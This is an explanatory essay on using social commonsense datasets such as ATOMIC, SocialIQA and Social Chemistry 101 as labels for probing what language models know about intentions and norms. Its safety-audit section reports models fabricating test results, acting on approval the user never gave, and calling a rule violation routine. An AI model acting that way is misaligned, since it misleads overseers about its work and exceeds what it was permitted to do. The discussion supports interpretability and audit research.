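# Social commonsense knowledge graphs as targets for probing what language models know about intentions, reactions and norms

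## What social commonsense graphs record, and what it means to look for that knowledge inside a model

A social commonsense graph is a collection of linked statements about everyday events, their causes and their effects on people. Most adults could supply these statements from memory. For example, someone who makes a colleague's coffee probably wants to be helpful, and the colleague will probably feel grateful. Because everyone knows such things, people seldom write them down, so researchers who wanted a record had to ask people for it.

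Three collections matter most. *ATOMIC* (Sap, Le Bras and colleagues, 2018) contains about 877,000 short statements from crowd workers on why people act as they do and what follows, for some 24,000 common events. *SOCIAL IQA* (Sap, Rashkin and colleagues, 2019) consists of roughly 38,000 multiple-choice questions about motives, feelings and next actions, based on ATOMIC's events. *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) contains 292,000 rules of thumb, each a judgment of an action, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am". Only ATOMIC is strictly a graph, but the other two cover the same kind of knowledge.

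Researchers built these collections mainly to teach and test language models. Interpretability researchers, who study what a model computes between input and output, can also use them as a source of labeled examples, which they usually need to search a model for something. A label might mark one act as kind and another as rude, and the collections supply hundreds of thousands of such labels. It is unclear whether they are good labels for knowledge about people, and the first problem is the form of the data.

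### One birthplace, many reasons to make coffee

A graph is made up of triples, each consisting of a first item, a relation and a second item. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) uses the triple (Dante, born-in, Florence) as its example of a fact. The table shows this triple beside part of ATOMIC's entry for "PersonX makes PersonY's coffee", where PersonX and PersonY stand for anybody.

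| First item | Relation | Second item |
|---|---|---|
| Dante | born-in | Florence |
| PersonX makes PersonY's coffee | xIntent: why PersonX did it | wanted to be helpful |
| PersonX makes PersonY's coffee | oReact: how others feel afterwards | appreciative; grateful |
| PersonX makes PersonY's coffee | xNeed: what PersonX has to do first | put the coffee in the filter |
| PersonX makes PersonY's coffee | xEffect: what happens to PersonX | gets thanked |
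| PersonX makes PersonY's coffee | xAttr: how PersonX comes across | helpful; deferential |

The Dante triple is an encyclopedic fact about a named thing, and it has one agreed answer. *Factual Probing Is [MASK]* (2021) classifies place of birth as a many-to-one relation, since many people share a birthplace but each person has only one. Some encyclopedic relations allow several answers. France borders more than one country, for example, but an atlas lists them all, and any other answer is wrong.

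No list of reasons for making someone a coffee is complete. PersonX may want to be helpful, but may also be a barista or a husband making an apology. Even the short entry above suggests more than one motive, because a "helpful" friend and a "deferential" junior employee make coffee for different reasons. Sap and colleagues accepted this from the start. They asked up to three workers per event for as many as four likely answers each, and described the result as "a distribution over *likely* inferences". A reason may therefore be missing from ATOMIC only because none of the workers thought of it.

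No one can check why PersonX made the coffee, as they could check where Dante was born, because PersonX does not exist. The intent relation (xIntent) records what a few people expect such a person to intend, and the reaction relations (xReact for the person acting, oReact for others) record what they expect people to feel. This is useful knowledge about expectations, but an intent label can at best be right about what onlookers would guess.

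Several norms can apply to the same situation and support different judgments. One situation in *Social Chemistry 101* is punching a friend who stole from the narrator. Its rules of thumb include that injuring a person is unacceptable, that people should not steal, and that it is OK to want revenge. Forbes and colleagues kept all of these because they wanted to describe how people judge a situation from different sides, not to settle who was right.

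Older knowledge bases cannot substitute for this material. Sap and colleagues say that most of them contain knowledge of "what", with far less about "how" and "why". They compared ATOMIC with ConceptNet, a large general-purpose graph of everyday concepts, by matching the two graphs' relations as best they could. At most 5% of ATOMIC's intent triples and 2% of its reaction triples had a counterpart in ConceptNet.

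### What there is to look at inside a model

A language model is a program that takes in a text and computes how likely each possible next word is. It writes by choosing a word, adding it to the text and running again. As Laubrock (2026) explains in *Represented but misread*, the model splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them in several dozen steps called layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for every token, called the token's hidden state. A hidden state can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones, and the model predicts the next word from the last token's hidden state after the final layer.

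In the prompt "Alex makes Jordan's coffee. How does Jordan feel?", the hidden states at the final question mark can contain information about the coffee, but those at "Alex" cannot, because the coffee is mentioned later. If the model computes anything that amounts to "Jordan is probably grateful", and its answer depends on it, the model's intermediate activations must contain some trace of that inference.

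A model's hidden states are unlabelled numbers, and a probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a label from them. The category it learns to predict, such as "the other person feels grateful", is its target label. If the probe also succeeds on sentences it has not seen, the hidden states contain information that correlates with gratitude. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) stress in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that someone has to define the concept precisely enough to build good data for it. A poorly defined category produces a poor probe, however good the model is. The probe can also find only what its makers were already looking for.

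This is one reason encyclopedic relations remain such popular targets. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) searched for the parts of a model's computation from which a simple probe can best tell such relations apart. Even for these relations, accuracy varied with how specific the relation was, and social relations are much less specific than most.

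A probe only reads a model's hidden states, while an intervention changes a hidden state as the model runs so that the researcher can check whether the output changes too. In activation patching, the researcher copies a hidden state from one run into another, for instance from a run in which Alex makes the coffee into one in which Alex spills it. In steering, the researcher adds a fixed list of numbers, called a direction, to the hidden states to push the model's behavior one way. These methods are possible because a language model is a computer program, so researchers can record, replace and restore any of its states.

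### Three meanings of "the model knows"

Someone who says that a model knows Jordan will be grateful might mean that it answers correctly when asked, that a probe can decode the information from its hidden states, or that the model uses the information to produce its output. Evidence for one of these claims is weak evidence for the others, though people often conflate them.

Petroni and colleagues count a model as knowing a fact if it can correctly fill the blank in a sentence such as "Dante was born in ___". In 2019, they found that BERT-large, a leading model at the time, recovered many facts this way but did very poorly on some relations, particularly those that link many subjects to many objects. Models have improved enormously since then, but their answers are still hard to mark, because "Alex made the coffee in order to ___" has no single right ending, and a marker who accepts only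 the endings in ATOMIC will reject some sensible ones.

A model's hidden states can also contain knowledge that its answers don't show. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) measures this gap. For each question, it pairs every collected correct answer with every incorrect one, and defines knowledge as the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score. Three correct and seven incorrect answers make 21 pairs, so a scoring method that ranks 18 of them correctly gives a knowledge measure of about 0.86. The score can be external, using only the probabilities the model gives to its words, or internal, using a probe on the hidden states. If the internal score yields a higher knowledge measure than every external one by a clear margin, the paper calls the difference hidden knowledge.

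On about 1,700 questions and three small open models, the internal measure was 40% higher on average in relative terms, with the gap ranging from 14% for a Llama model to 57% for a Gemma one. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one, yet the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts. This striking result depends heavily on the choice of facts. Gekhman and colleagues picked relations such as spouse and record label because the answers are hard to guess and unambiguous. Their calculation requires every answer to be classed as either correct or incorrect. They consider it straightforward to extend the method to questions with several correct answers, and it would be for a question about bordering countries. For the coffee triple, someone would first have to decide which unlisted reasons count as wrong.

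Post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, can change how well a model's answers reflect the information in its internal states. Laubrock compared six models before and after this stage. In every model, probes identified whether negated statements were true with accuracy at or near the maximum. Several of the raw models answered badly, but post-training corrected their answers. When the models had to judge whether a person or an AI wrote a German text, post-training made their answers less accurate on average, although probes still separated the texts well. A poor score on social questions therefore does not show that the model lacks the information.

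A probe's high accuracy also does not show that the model uses the information the probe extracts. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports controlled tests in which a probe extracted a property with high accuracy even though the model did not need that property for its task. Sharkey and colleagues therefore recommend treating probe results as hypotheses and following them up with interventions or other methods.

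One way to follow up is to remove a property from the hidden states and measure how the model's performance changes, as *Amnesic Probing* (2020) does. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* points out that if performance holds, the model evidently did not need the property, but if it drops, the removal may have taken out other information too.

Replacing the information can be more telling. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses Othello-GPT, a small model that predicts moves in the board game Othello. When researchers altered its internal representation of the board, its predicted moves changed systematically, as expected. This is very clear evidence that the model uses that representation. But an Othello board has only 64 squares with three possible states each, and researchers can check its true state, whereas they have no comparable record of Jordan's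 feelings.

The closest social example, *They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026), is about a sender's intent. In its test messages, someone shares something they made, such as a birdhouse, and wants either recognition or criticism. An earlier clause sets the intent, and the final message is identical in both versions. A probe on a small Qwen model distinguished the two intents perfectly, even for phrasings it had not seen, where a classifier that only counted words did no better than chance. Yet when the sender wanted recognition, the model's replies fit that intent only 65% of the time and otherwise offered unrequested feedback. Steering raised the share of fitting replies to 98%.

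So the intent was decodable, but the default reply often didn't reflect it. This gap appeared in three of six models, while the replies of the other three mostly fit the intent already. Steering with the average difference between the two kinds of hidden state, at the layer where the probe worked best, failed, and Kwon had to search for a direction and a layer that worked. At full strength, steering could even override an explicit request for criticism. The steering result shows that researchers can make the model act on the intent, but not that it normally does.

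Kwon also wrote the messages and so decided what the sender wanted. ATOMIC's users lack this advantage because an xIntent label is a crowd worker's guess about what a hypothetical person wanted.

### Why a safety checker would care

To deceive someone effectively, it helps to anticipate what they will believe, what would make them suspicious and how they will react, which an encyclopedia doesn't record. *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, 2025) reviews work on models' ability to attribute mental states to others, and links stronger ability to more targeted deception, social engineering and AI agents exploiting one another. The same ability makes a model a better tutor or assistant, so finding it is not by itself cause for alarm. A safety audit (an examination of a model for dangerous behavior) also has to determine how the model uses it.

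Developers already look inside models for this kind of knowledge. For Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, investigators used a tool that translates hidden states into plain English descriptions. In one coding session, the model reported that a new strategy "wins decisively" in its test runs, though it had run no tests. The descriptions of its hidden states at that point included that the passage was fabricated. In another case, a model took a consequential step while internally representing the user as having approved it, though the user had not. In a third, a model broke a rule and described the act as routine while internally representing it as wrong. Anthropic did not regard any of these cases as a sign of significant misalignment, and most of the transcripts came from an early version of the model.

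The case for using ATOMIC and *Social Chemistry 101* is that they try to label approval, wrongdoing and the intention behind an act, rather than facts such as birthplaces. But they describe ordinary people in kitchens, offices and quarrels with neighbors, whereas an auditor wants to know about the model's own conduct. The labels don't guarantee that a probe that learned wrongdoing from examples such as running a blender at 5am would also detect it when an AI agent bypasses a permission check.

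## How the labels were made: ATOMIC, SocialIQA and Social Chemistry 101

All three collections began with short pieces of existing text, such as a line from a short story or the title of a forum post. Crowd workers then added what a reader would normally take for granted. The workers' exact task matters to anyone using the results as target labels, because writing a reason in one's own words produces a different kind of label from picking the best of three answers or choosing a point on a scale. The instructions also determine whether a label records the worker's own opinion or a guess at other people's.

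### From story fragments to 877,108 triples

ATOMIC grew out of a smaller project, *Event2Mind* (Rashkin, Sap and colleagues, 2018), which aimed to record why people do things and how everyone involved feels afterwards. Its events are short phrases built around a verb, collected from four sources: ROCStories (a set of short everyday stories), Google's counts of word sequences in English books, a large collection of blog posts, and the verb idioms in the online dictionary Wiktionary. ROCStories supplied 13,627 of the 24,716 events.

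To make the phrases general, the researchers replaced people with PersonX, PersonY and so on, and replaced rare details with a blank. "PersonX eats pasta for dinner" stays unchanged if the combination is common enough in the source, and otherwise becomes "PersonX eats ___ for dinner". Without names, it can be unclear whether PersonX is eating their own lunch or PersonY's, which has very different implications. Workers therefore selected the plausible readings first, which eliminated 8,406 of 17,806 candidates.

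Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then answered questions about each event. They judged whether it made sense and whether PersonX caused it willingly. If so, they listed up to three reasons. They also listed up to three of PersonX's feelings in reaction to the event and, if it affected anyone else, up to three of theirs. For "PersonX drinks a cup of coffee", the reasons included waking up, PersonX's reactions included feeling alert, and nobody else had a reaction.

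Rashkin and colleagues measured agreement only on the multiple-choice parts, such as whether PersonX acted willingly. They used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases in which two workers agree, and p_e is the share in which they would agree by chance. The average was 0.45, so workers disagreed a little over half as often as they would by chance. Scores were highest for events from ROCStories, at 0.57, and lowest for those from Google's word sequences, at 0.39.

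Workers agreed more often than a kappa of 0.45 might suggest, because their answers were very lopsided. They judged 86% of events to be willing acts. Two people who each said yes 86% of the time would agree on about 76% of events by chance, so the kappa of 0.48 for this question corresponds to raw agreement of roughly 87%. The imbalance also affects probes, since one that labels every event as intentional would score 86% without distinguishing intentional events from unintentional ones.

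For ATOMIC, Sap and colleagues kept this design but increased the number of relations from three to nine. They collected 24,313 base events from the same kinds of source, with the same frequency cut-offs, so the two sets of events probably overlap heavily. Three workers again decided who was who in each phrase, and Sap and colleagues kept a reading only if at least two workers accepted it.

The researchers split ATOMIC's nine relations across four tasks, one of which covered intents and reactions together. They asked for free text because workers need time to learn a long list of categories, and because fixed categories would probably leave out much of what people infer. Some questions don't apply to every event. For example, someone who trips over has no motive for doing so. For xIntent, xNeed and the three relations about other people, workers therefore first decided whether the question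 applied.

Sap's doctoral dissertation, *Positive AI with Social Commonsense Models* (2021), phrases each relation as a question. The table paraphrases these questions and gives example answers for the event "PersonX repels PersonY's attack". Its last column shows how often other workers judged ATOMIC's answers valid across a sample of events.

| Relation | Question | Example answer | Judged valid |
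|---|---|---|---|
| xIntent | Why does PersonX cause the event? | to protect others | 91.4% |
| xNeed | What does PersonX need to do beforehand? | know self-defense | 82.0% |
| xAttr | How would someone describe PersonX? | skilled; brave | 78.4% |
| xReact | How does PersonX feel afterwards? | angry | 95.2% |
| xWant | What does PersonX want to do next? | file a police report | 90.9% |
| xEffect | What happens to PersonX? | PersonX's heart races | 83.9% |
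| oReact | How do others feel afterwards? | weak | 86.1% |
| oWant | What do others want to do next? | attack PersonX again | 83.1% |
| oEffect | What happens to others? | PersonY falls back | 84.6% |

The finished graph has 877,108 triples, or about 36 per event. Of these, 212,598 concern mental states, 521,334 concern other events, and 143,176 describe PersonX. The mental-state group covers only xIntent, xReact and oReact. Sap and colleagues put xWant and oWant under events, although wanting to call the police is surely a mental state. A researcher looking for desires as well as motives and feelings would therefore need some of the event triples too.

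xIntent describes the intention that led to an event, while xWant describes what PersonX wants afterwards as a result. For example, PersonX fought back to protect others, then wanted to file a report. Both can take the form "PersonX wants to...", so a probe that only detected talk of wanting would confuse them.

Some types of answer are also repeated much more than others. The mental-state triples use about 52,000 distinct phrases, so each phrase appears in four triples on average. Descriptions of PersonX use about 11,500 phrases across 143,176 triples, an average of about 12 triples per phrase. Most phrases in the whole graph occur only once. The label "grateful" may have enough examples to train a probe, but a more specific reaction such as "proud of PersonX" may not.

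To check quality, Sap and colleagues drew 100 events at random from ATOMIC's test set. For each event, five workers selected the existing answers they thought were valid. On average they accepted 86.2%. They accepted reactions of the person acting most often and descriptions of that person least often, probably because it is easier to accept that someone might feel angry than to agree that they are brave.

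This test is fairly lenient because the judges only had to decide whether someone else's answer made sense, which is much easier than coming up with the same answer unprompted. The 95.2% validity for xReact therefore shows that most labels are plausible guesses, not that 95.2% of people would feel that way, or even that 95.2% of workers would have predicted it. A probe's makers may need to know which guess is the most common, but up to three workers per question are too few to show that.

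### Adding wrong answers

ATOMIC contains only answers that workers thought likely, but a multiple-choice test also needs wrong ones. For SocialIQA, Sap and colleagues again used Mechanical Turk, this time to turn ATOMIC's events into 37,588 questions in several steps. Each question has one correct answer and two incorrect ones.

1. Workers turned an event into a proper sentence. For instance, "PersonX spills ___ all over the floor" became "Alex spilled food all over the floor."
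2. Other tasks paired the sentence with a question generated from one of ATOMIC's nine relations, such as "What will Alex want to do next?" Workers expanded the sentence into a context 7 to 25 words longer, edited the question if necessary, and wrote two correct answers and two incorrect ones.
3. In a separate task, workers saw the same context with a different question and wrote two correct answers to that one. These became additional wrong answers to the original question.
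4. The researchers picked one of the correct answers at random, along with the two incorrect answers that followed least from it.

SocialIQA calls the third step question-switching. In the example of Alex's spilled food, workers who were asked what Alex needed to do before the spill answered "have slippery hands" and "get ready to eat". Both are sensible answers to that question, but not to the question of what Alex will want to do after the spill.

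Handwritten wrong answers tend to contain traces, such as extra negations, that a model can learn to spot without understanding the situation. Question-switching reduces this problem. Sap and colleagues compared the emotional tone of the different kinds of answer using a dictionary that rates words for pleasantness, intensity and dominance. Switched answers differed from correct ones by at most 0.1 standard deviations, considerably less than handwritten ones did. Some clues remain because the final questions mix both kinds of wrong answer. A BERT-large model given only the three answers, with no context or question, chose correctly 45.5% of the time, against 33.3% for guessing.

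An "incorrect" answer in SocialIQA may therefore be wrong only for the time or person in question. In one example, Remy gives a hotel concierge the details needed to check in, and the wrong answers to what Remy will want to do next include "arrive at a hotel", which Remy wanted to do earlier. In another, Aubrey loses to Alex at arm wrestling, and "ashamed" is wrong for Alex, though it would suit Aubrey. To separate right answers from wrong ones here, a probe needs information about when things happen and to whom. These wrong answers make SocialIQA a better test of social inference than absurd ones would, but they are poor examples of implausible behavior.

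The rewriting can also change what a question is about. In SocialIQA's example of reasoning about motivation, Tracy "accidentally" presses against Austin in a small elevator, and the question is why Tracy did this. The correct answer is to squeeze into the elevator. That may explain why Tracy was standing there, but it isn't a reason for doing something by accident. ATOMIC's workers gave intents only where they thought a motive applied, but detail added to the context can mean that a motive no longer applies.

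In SocialIQA, 29% of the questions ask what someone will want to do next, 21% ask how someone will feel, 15% ask for a description of a person, and 12% ask for a motivation. The remaining 23% or so ask what had to happen first or what happens as a result. Sap and colleagues merged the relations for the person acting with those for other people, so the share for feelings covers both xReact and oReact. Roughly 4,500 questions concern motivation, far fewer than a researcher interested in intent might expect from the total.

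Three workers then answered every question, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.70. For the 1,954 development questions and 2,224 test questions, the researchers added a round with five workers. They kept only questions on which a majority agreed, and removed some of the easier development and test questions with a classifier that relied on style. Three new workers then tried 900 questions from each set. Human accuracy was 87% on the development questions and 84% on the test questions.

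So people disagreed with the answer key about one time in seven, even after the researchers had discarded questions without a majority. Some of these disagreements must be careless mistakes. In others, two answers are probably defensible, and the key records the one most of the earlier workers preferred.

### Writing down the rules

Social Chemistry 101's rules of thumb cover whether an act was acceptable, which none of ATOMIC's nine relations does. The closest ATOMIC relation is xAttr, which describes how a person comes across, such as "lawful" for someone who calls the police.

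Forbes and colleagues started with 104,000 one-sentence situations:

- 32,000 titles of posts from r/confessions, a forum on the website Reddit for personal stories
- 30,000 titles from r/amitheasshole, where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong
- 30,000 sentences from ROCStories, most of them likely to involve two people
- 12,000 headlines from the advice column Dear Abby

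Many of the situations are therefore moral dilemmas or quarrels, though the ROCStories sentences are generally milder. Readers of r/amitheasshole vote on who was in the wrong, but Forbes and colleagues left these votes out.

Workers wrote between one and five rules for each situation, as if explaining acceptable behavior to a five-year-old. Each rule had to make sense without the situation and express a distinct idea, so "it's irresponsible to avoid your chores" and "it's responsible to do your chores" would count as one. Rules also had to be general without being vague. For someone who didn't tip a cashier last Tuesday, "It's rude to be cheap" is too vague, and a rule about last Tuesday is too specific. The guidelines recommend something like "It's usually OK not to tip cashiers in retail or grocery stores".

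This produced 292,000 rules, 260,000 of them unique. Quality control relied heavily on screening the writers. Candidates took a paid test on the guidelines, then worked on a few situations while the researchers reviewed every rule they wrote. They could then join the main group of writers, whose work the researchers spot-checked. In total, 137 workers took part.

In the next stage, usually a different worker broke each rule down. The worker isolated the action in "It is rude to run a blender at 5am", namely running a blender at 5am, and then graded it. Forbes and colleagues count 12 attributes. The eleven with fixed options are these:

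| Attribute | What the worker decides | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Category | What kind of rule is it? | morality or ethics; social norm; advice; "it is what it is" |
| Moral foundations | Which basic moral concerns does it involve? | care/harm; fairness/cheating; loyalty/betrayal; authority/subversion; sanctity/degradation |
| Agreement with the rule | How many people probably agree with it? | under 1%; about 5–25%; about 50%; about 75–90%; over 90% |
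| Agreement with the judgment | How many people would probably judge the action this way? | the same five bands |
| Agency | Is the action something one does or something one experiences? | agency; experience |
| Social judgment | How does the rule judge the action? | very bad; bad; expected or OK; good; very good |
| Legality | Is the action legal where the worker lives? | illegal; depends or tolerated; legal |
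| Cultural pressure | How much pressure do the worker or people they know feel? | five steps from strong pressure against to strong pressure for |
| Target | Who should follow the rule? | a person in the situation |
| Candidate character | For whom is the action most relevant? | a person in the situation |
| Taking the action | Is that person doing it? | explicitly not; probably not; hypothetical; probable; explicit |

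The moral foundations come from a theory in social psychology that traces moral reasoning to a few innate concerns. A rule can involve several foundations or none. The last three attributes link a rule to the people in the situation. Researchers would need these attributes to probe for who broke a rule as well as for the rule itself.

These attributes reflect different points of view. For social judgment, workers had to record the judgment expressed in the rule even if they disagreed with it. They could signal their doubts through the agreement ratings, in which they estimated what other people think. Legality labels depend on where the worker lives, and workers rated cultural pressure by their own feelings. A probe that predicts "very bad" may therefore have learned how somebody worded a rule rather than what most people condemn.

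An online copy of the data, Hugging Face's *social chemestry 101*, stores the grades as numbers. Judgment and pressure run from −2 to 2, and agreement from 0 to 4. For the rule "It is wrong to hurt your significant other", the action gets −2 for judgment, −2 for pressure and 4 for agreement, all at the ends of their scales.

The middle of the judgment scale is much less clear, because zero stands for both "expected" and "OK". In the same copy, paying your bills (an obligation) and not caring for Christmas (a matter of taste) both get a zero. The pressure grades separate them, with 2 for the bills and 0 for Christmas. A probe trained on judgment alone would therefore be trained to give duties and permissions the same label.

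Some grades look wrong. "It is okay to need space from family" is graded −1 ("bad"), and "It's wrong to be angry with your partner over money" is graded 0. In both cases, the worker apparently graded the action by some other standard instead of copying the rule's judgment as instructed. Two rows can't show how common this is, but researchers could easily estimate it by comparing each grade with the wording of its rule.

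When Forbes and colleagues plotted the grades against each other, they found that illegal acts cluster among those that people agree are bad and feel strong pressure not to do. For other acts, moral judgment and social pressure often don't match. People regard some acts as good or bad but feel free to choose either way, and they feel strong pressure over others that they don't judge as good or bad. "Norm violation" could therefore refer to at least three labels (badness, pressure or illegality), and a researcher has to choose which to probe for.

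The numbers are also only ranks, so the step from "bad" to "very bad" may not be as large as the step from "OK" to "bad". Forbes and colleagues acknowledge that treating such grades as ordinary numbers is improper, and present their plots only as illustrations. A probe that fits a straight line to the grades would also assume that the steps are equal.

Forbes and colleagues took their approach from descriptive ethics, which studies what people actually judge to be right or wrong. They limit the project to English-speaking cultures in North America, and note that the acceptability of greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek, for example, varies widely between cultures. They also had 50 workers grade each of 400 rules to study how grades vary with a worker's background. A label in Social Chemistry 101 is thus evidence of what some North American workers expected in 2020 or shortly before,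 and Forbes and colleagues don't claim it shows more.

### What a probe would have to learn

A probe needs a fixed set of categories and examples of each. The three collections differ in how much of this they already provide.

| Collection | What workers produced | Form of the target label | What the researcher still has to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATOMIC | Likely motives, feelings, needs and effects | Free text | How to group the answers, and what counts as a wrong one |
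| SocialIQA | A context, a question and possible answers | One correct choice among three | Whether the probe is tracking the situation or the wording |
| Social Chemistry 101 | A rule and grades for it | Mostly fixed categories, several of them ordered | Which attribute to use, and whose view it represents |

Of the three datasets, ATOMIC needs the most preparation before its labels can be used for probing. Its free text is rich, but a probe can't learn thousands of categories that have one or two examples each, so someone has to group the answers first. Sorting reactions into pleasant and unpleasant would work well for one event in *Event2Mind*, where PersonX yells at PersonY and the others feel shocked, humiliated or mad at PersonX, but it fails for another, where PersonX drops a hint and the others feel oblivious, surprised or grateful. Forcing these last three reactions into one category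 would discard the variety that the workers recorded.

A probe trained on ATOMIC also needs negative examples, which the graph doesn't contain. Researchers could take answers from unrelated events, for instance by pairing "PersonX makes PersonY's coffee" with a reaction to a burglary. But common feelings such as "happy" fit many events, so some of these answers would happen to be correct, and the probe would be scored as wrong for accepting them.

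SocialIQA includes wrong answers for each question, and the task is easy to score. A researcher can give a model the context, the question and one answer at a time, and train a probe to predict from the hidden states whether that answer is correct. However, the label only identifies the best of three options for one question, and a phrase that is wrong there may be correct for another question. The labels are therefore better suited to testing whether a model has understood a particular situation than to finding a stable internal representation of, say, gratitude.

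The graded categories of Social Chemistry 101 are the most convenient targets for probing because every action is already placed on the same few scales. But that required difficult decisions earlier, when the researchers designed the scales and the workers had to fit their judgments to them. ATOMIC's free-text answers are less convenient, but later researchers can group them differently.

### Why SocialIQA is not an independent check on ATOMIC

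SocialIQA was built from ATOMIC, so it is not an independent test of a probe trained on ATOMIC's reactions. Every context in SocialIQA began as an ATOMIC event, and every question came from one of ATOMIC's nine relations. If ATOMIC's workers had marked a relation as not applying to an event, for example because they thought the event affected nobody else, the researchers generated no question about that relation. Any gaps or biases in ATOMIC's events and relations would therefore carry over to SocialIQA.

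SocialIQA's workers wrote new contexts and answers, so good performance on both ATOMIC and SocialIQA would show that a probe can work with names, fuller sentences and different wording. This matters because a probe may well rely on the token "PersonX" or the clipped style of ATOMIC's phrases. Good performance on both can't show that the probe works for other kinds of situations.

A probe may also be tested on events it has already seen. Sap and colleagues split ATOMIC's events into 80% for training, 10% for development and 10% for testing, and put events that start with the same two content words in the same part. They then placed each SocialIQA question in the same part as the event it came from. Researchers need to keep to this split to test a probe on new events, because training it on all of ATOMIC would show it the event behind every SocialIQA test question.

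Social Chemistry 101 is more independent, though not completely. It collects a different kind of judgment, but 30,000 of its situations come from ROCStories, which was also the largest source of events for *Event2Mind* and one of the sources for ATOMIC. The other 74,000 come from Reddit and Dear Abby. Hugging Face's copy lists the source of every rule, so a researcher who wants a cleaner test can leave out the ROCStories rules.

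## Coverage: which events, relations and people the graphs include

Gaps in a graph limit what researchers can probe with it. ATOMIC covers everyday motives and feelings much better than older graphs. But it has no relation for mistaken beliefs, hidden motives or long plans, and later collections fill only some of these gaps.

### Overlap with older graphs

Sap and colleagues compared ATOMIC with ConceptNet, accepting several ConceptNet relations as equivalents of each ATOMIC relation. For example, an intent could match MotivatedByGoal, CausesDesire, HasSubevent or HasFirstSubevent. Even so, the overlap was at most 7% for wants, 6% for needs and effects, 5% for intents, 2% for reactions and 0% for descriptions of PersonX.

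Much of the gap exists because ConceptNet contains only 25% of ATOMIC's events, and a triple can't match if its event is missing. If ATOMIC's intents are spread evenly over its events, ConceptNet has about a fifth of the intents for the events it does contain.

OpenCyc, the open version of a long-running project to write common sense in formal logic, contains about 2 million facts but only 0.42% of ATOMIC's events, or roughly 100. Sap and colleagues found that 99.8% of OpenCyc's relations classify things, define them or format text.

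Hwang, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2020), in *(COMET-)ATOMIC 2020*, compared ATOMIC with a smaller, commonsense-only part of ConceptNet and found 0.1% of ATOMIC's triples there. They first reduced words to their base forms, but matches still depended on wording ("to be nice" would not match "to be kind"), so figures like these exaggerate how much the graphs differ in meaning. Wording probably doesn't explain most of the gap, though, because about 90% of ConceptNet's 3.4 million English triples classify things or link related words.

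### What ATOMIC 2020 added

Hwang and colleagues' ATOMIC 2020 graph has 1.33 million triples and 23 relations. Nine of the relations come from ATOMIC, and the table lists the other 14.

| New relation | What it records | Example | Triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ObjectUse | What someone can use a thing for | popcorn bucket: holding popcorn; wearing as a hat | 165,590 |
| HinderedBy | What could prevent an event | X adopts a cat: X is allergic to cats | 106,658 |
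| isFilledBy | What fits the blank in an event | X catches ___ in the act: a burglar | 33,266 |
| isBefore | What may happen later | X runs out of steam: X hits the showers | 23,208 |
| isAfter | What may have happened earlier | X runs out of steam: X exercises in the gym | 22,453 |
| AtLocation | Where something is likely to be | gambler: casino | 20,221 |
| HasSubEvent | A step within an event | X runs out of steam: become tired | 12,845 |
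| CapableOf | What something can do | surgeon: operate on a patient | 7,968 |
| HasProperty | What something is like | rose: red | 5,617 |
| MadeUpOf | Parts or ingredients | cake: eggs | 3,345 |
| NotDesires | What someone doesn't want, in general | doctors: malpractice suit | 2,838 |
| Desires | What someone wants, in general | doctors: cure patient | 2,737 |
| Causes | A cause outside anyone's intentions | bad weather: power outages | 376 |
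| xReason | An explanation after the fact | X walks: the car has broken down | 334 |

To collect hindrances for the HinderedBy relation, Hwang and colleagues turned each event into a wish, such as "X wants to adopt a cat", and asked workers what might get in the way. Answers could be personal (an allergy), situational (no pet stores nearby) or social (a landlord who bans pets). The social ones matter most here, since other people's rules often determine whether someone gets what they want. But HinderedBy doesn't record how X would respond to the ban, for example by accepting it or hiding the cat.

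xReason separates an explanation from an intention. PersonX walks because the car has broken down, but does so in order to get home. The relation would suit accidents, like the bump in the elevator that SocialIQA treats as motivated, but 334 triples are very few.

ATOMIC 2020 has 52% more triples than ATOMIC overall, but only about 4% more for intents and reactions. Researchers who want labels for motives and feelings therefore gain little by switching to it.

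A bigger graph doesn't solve this problem either. In *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation*, West, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021) built *ATOMIC10x* by having OpenAI's language model GPT-3 write 6.46 million triples about 165,000 events. They used seven existing relations but left out all three about other people's feelings, wants and experiences. The graph has over a million xReact triples but only about 2,000 distinct reactions, while the 62,000 human-written xReact triples they compared it with have about 12,000. Having many examples of each reaction is convenient for training a probe, but the labels record what one language model wrote about people, which makes them a strange standard for judging what another model knows.

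### What the relations cannot express

ATOMIC's workers answered in free text, so almost any idea could appear somewhere in the graph. But some ideas have no category of their own, so researchers can't easily collect examples of them or tell whether a worker considered them.

False beliefs are one such gap. A copy of ATOMIC 2020 on Hugging Face includes the event "PersonX accuses PersonY of cheating", after which PersonX wants "to forgive" or "to make him understand". In a closely related entry, the accused person wants "to not make the same mistake". These answers seem to assume the accusation is true. No relation records whether PersonY really cheated, so the graph can't distinguish a correct accusation from a sincere but mistaken one.

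The graphs also omit beliefs about beliefs. For example, PersonX may know that an accusation is false, and PersonY may realize that PersonX knows this. A graph can record PersonY's anger, but not which of these beliefs caused it.

ATOMIC can list several intents for one event, but they cover different possible situations. The PersonX who makes coffee to be helpful and the one who makes it to apologize may be different people, so the graph can't show that one person had both motives, or that they would admit to only one.

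Long plans pose a similar problem. xNeed covers one step before an event and xWant covers one step after, and workers supplied isBefore and isAfter by writing three-sentence stories around the event. A researcher could join many triples into a longer sequence, but nothing guarantees that PersonX stays the same person. PersonX might be a friend paying a compliment in one triple and a salesperson in the next. The links also give only the order of events, so they don't show that someone did the first thing in order to achieve the fifth.

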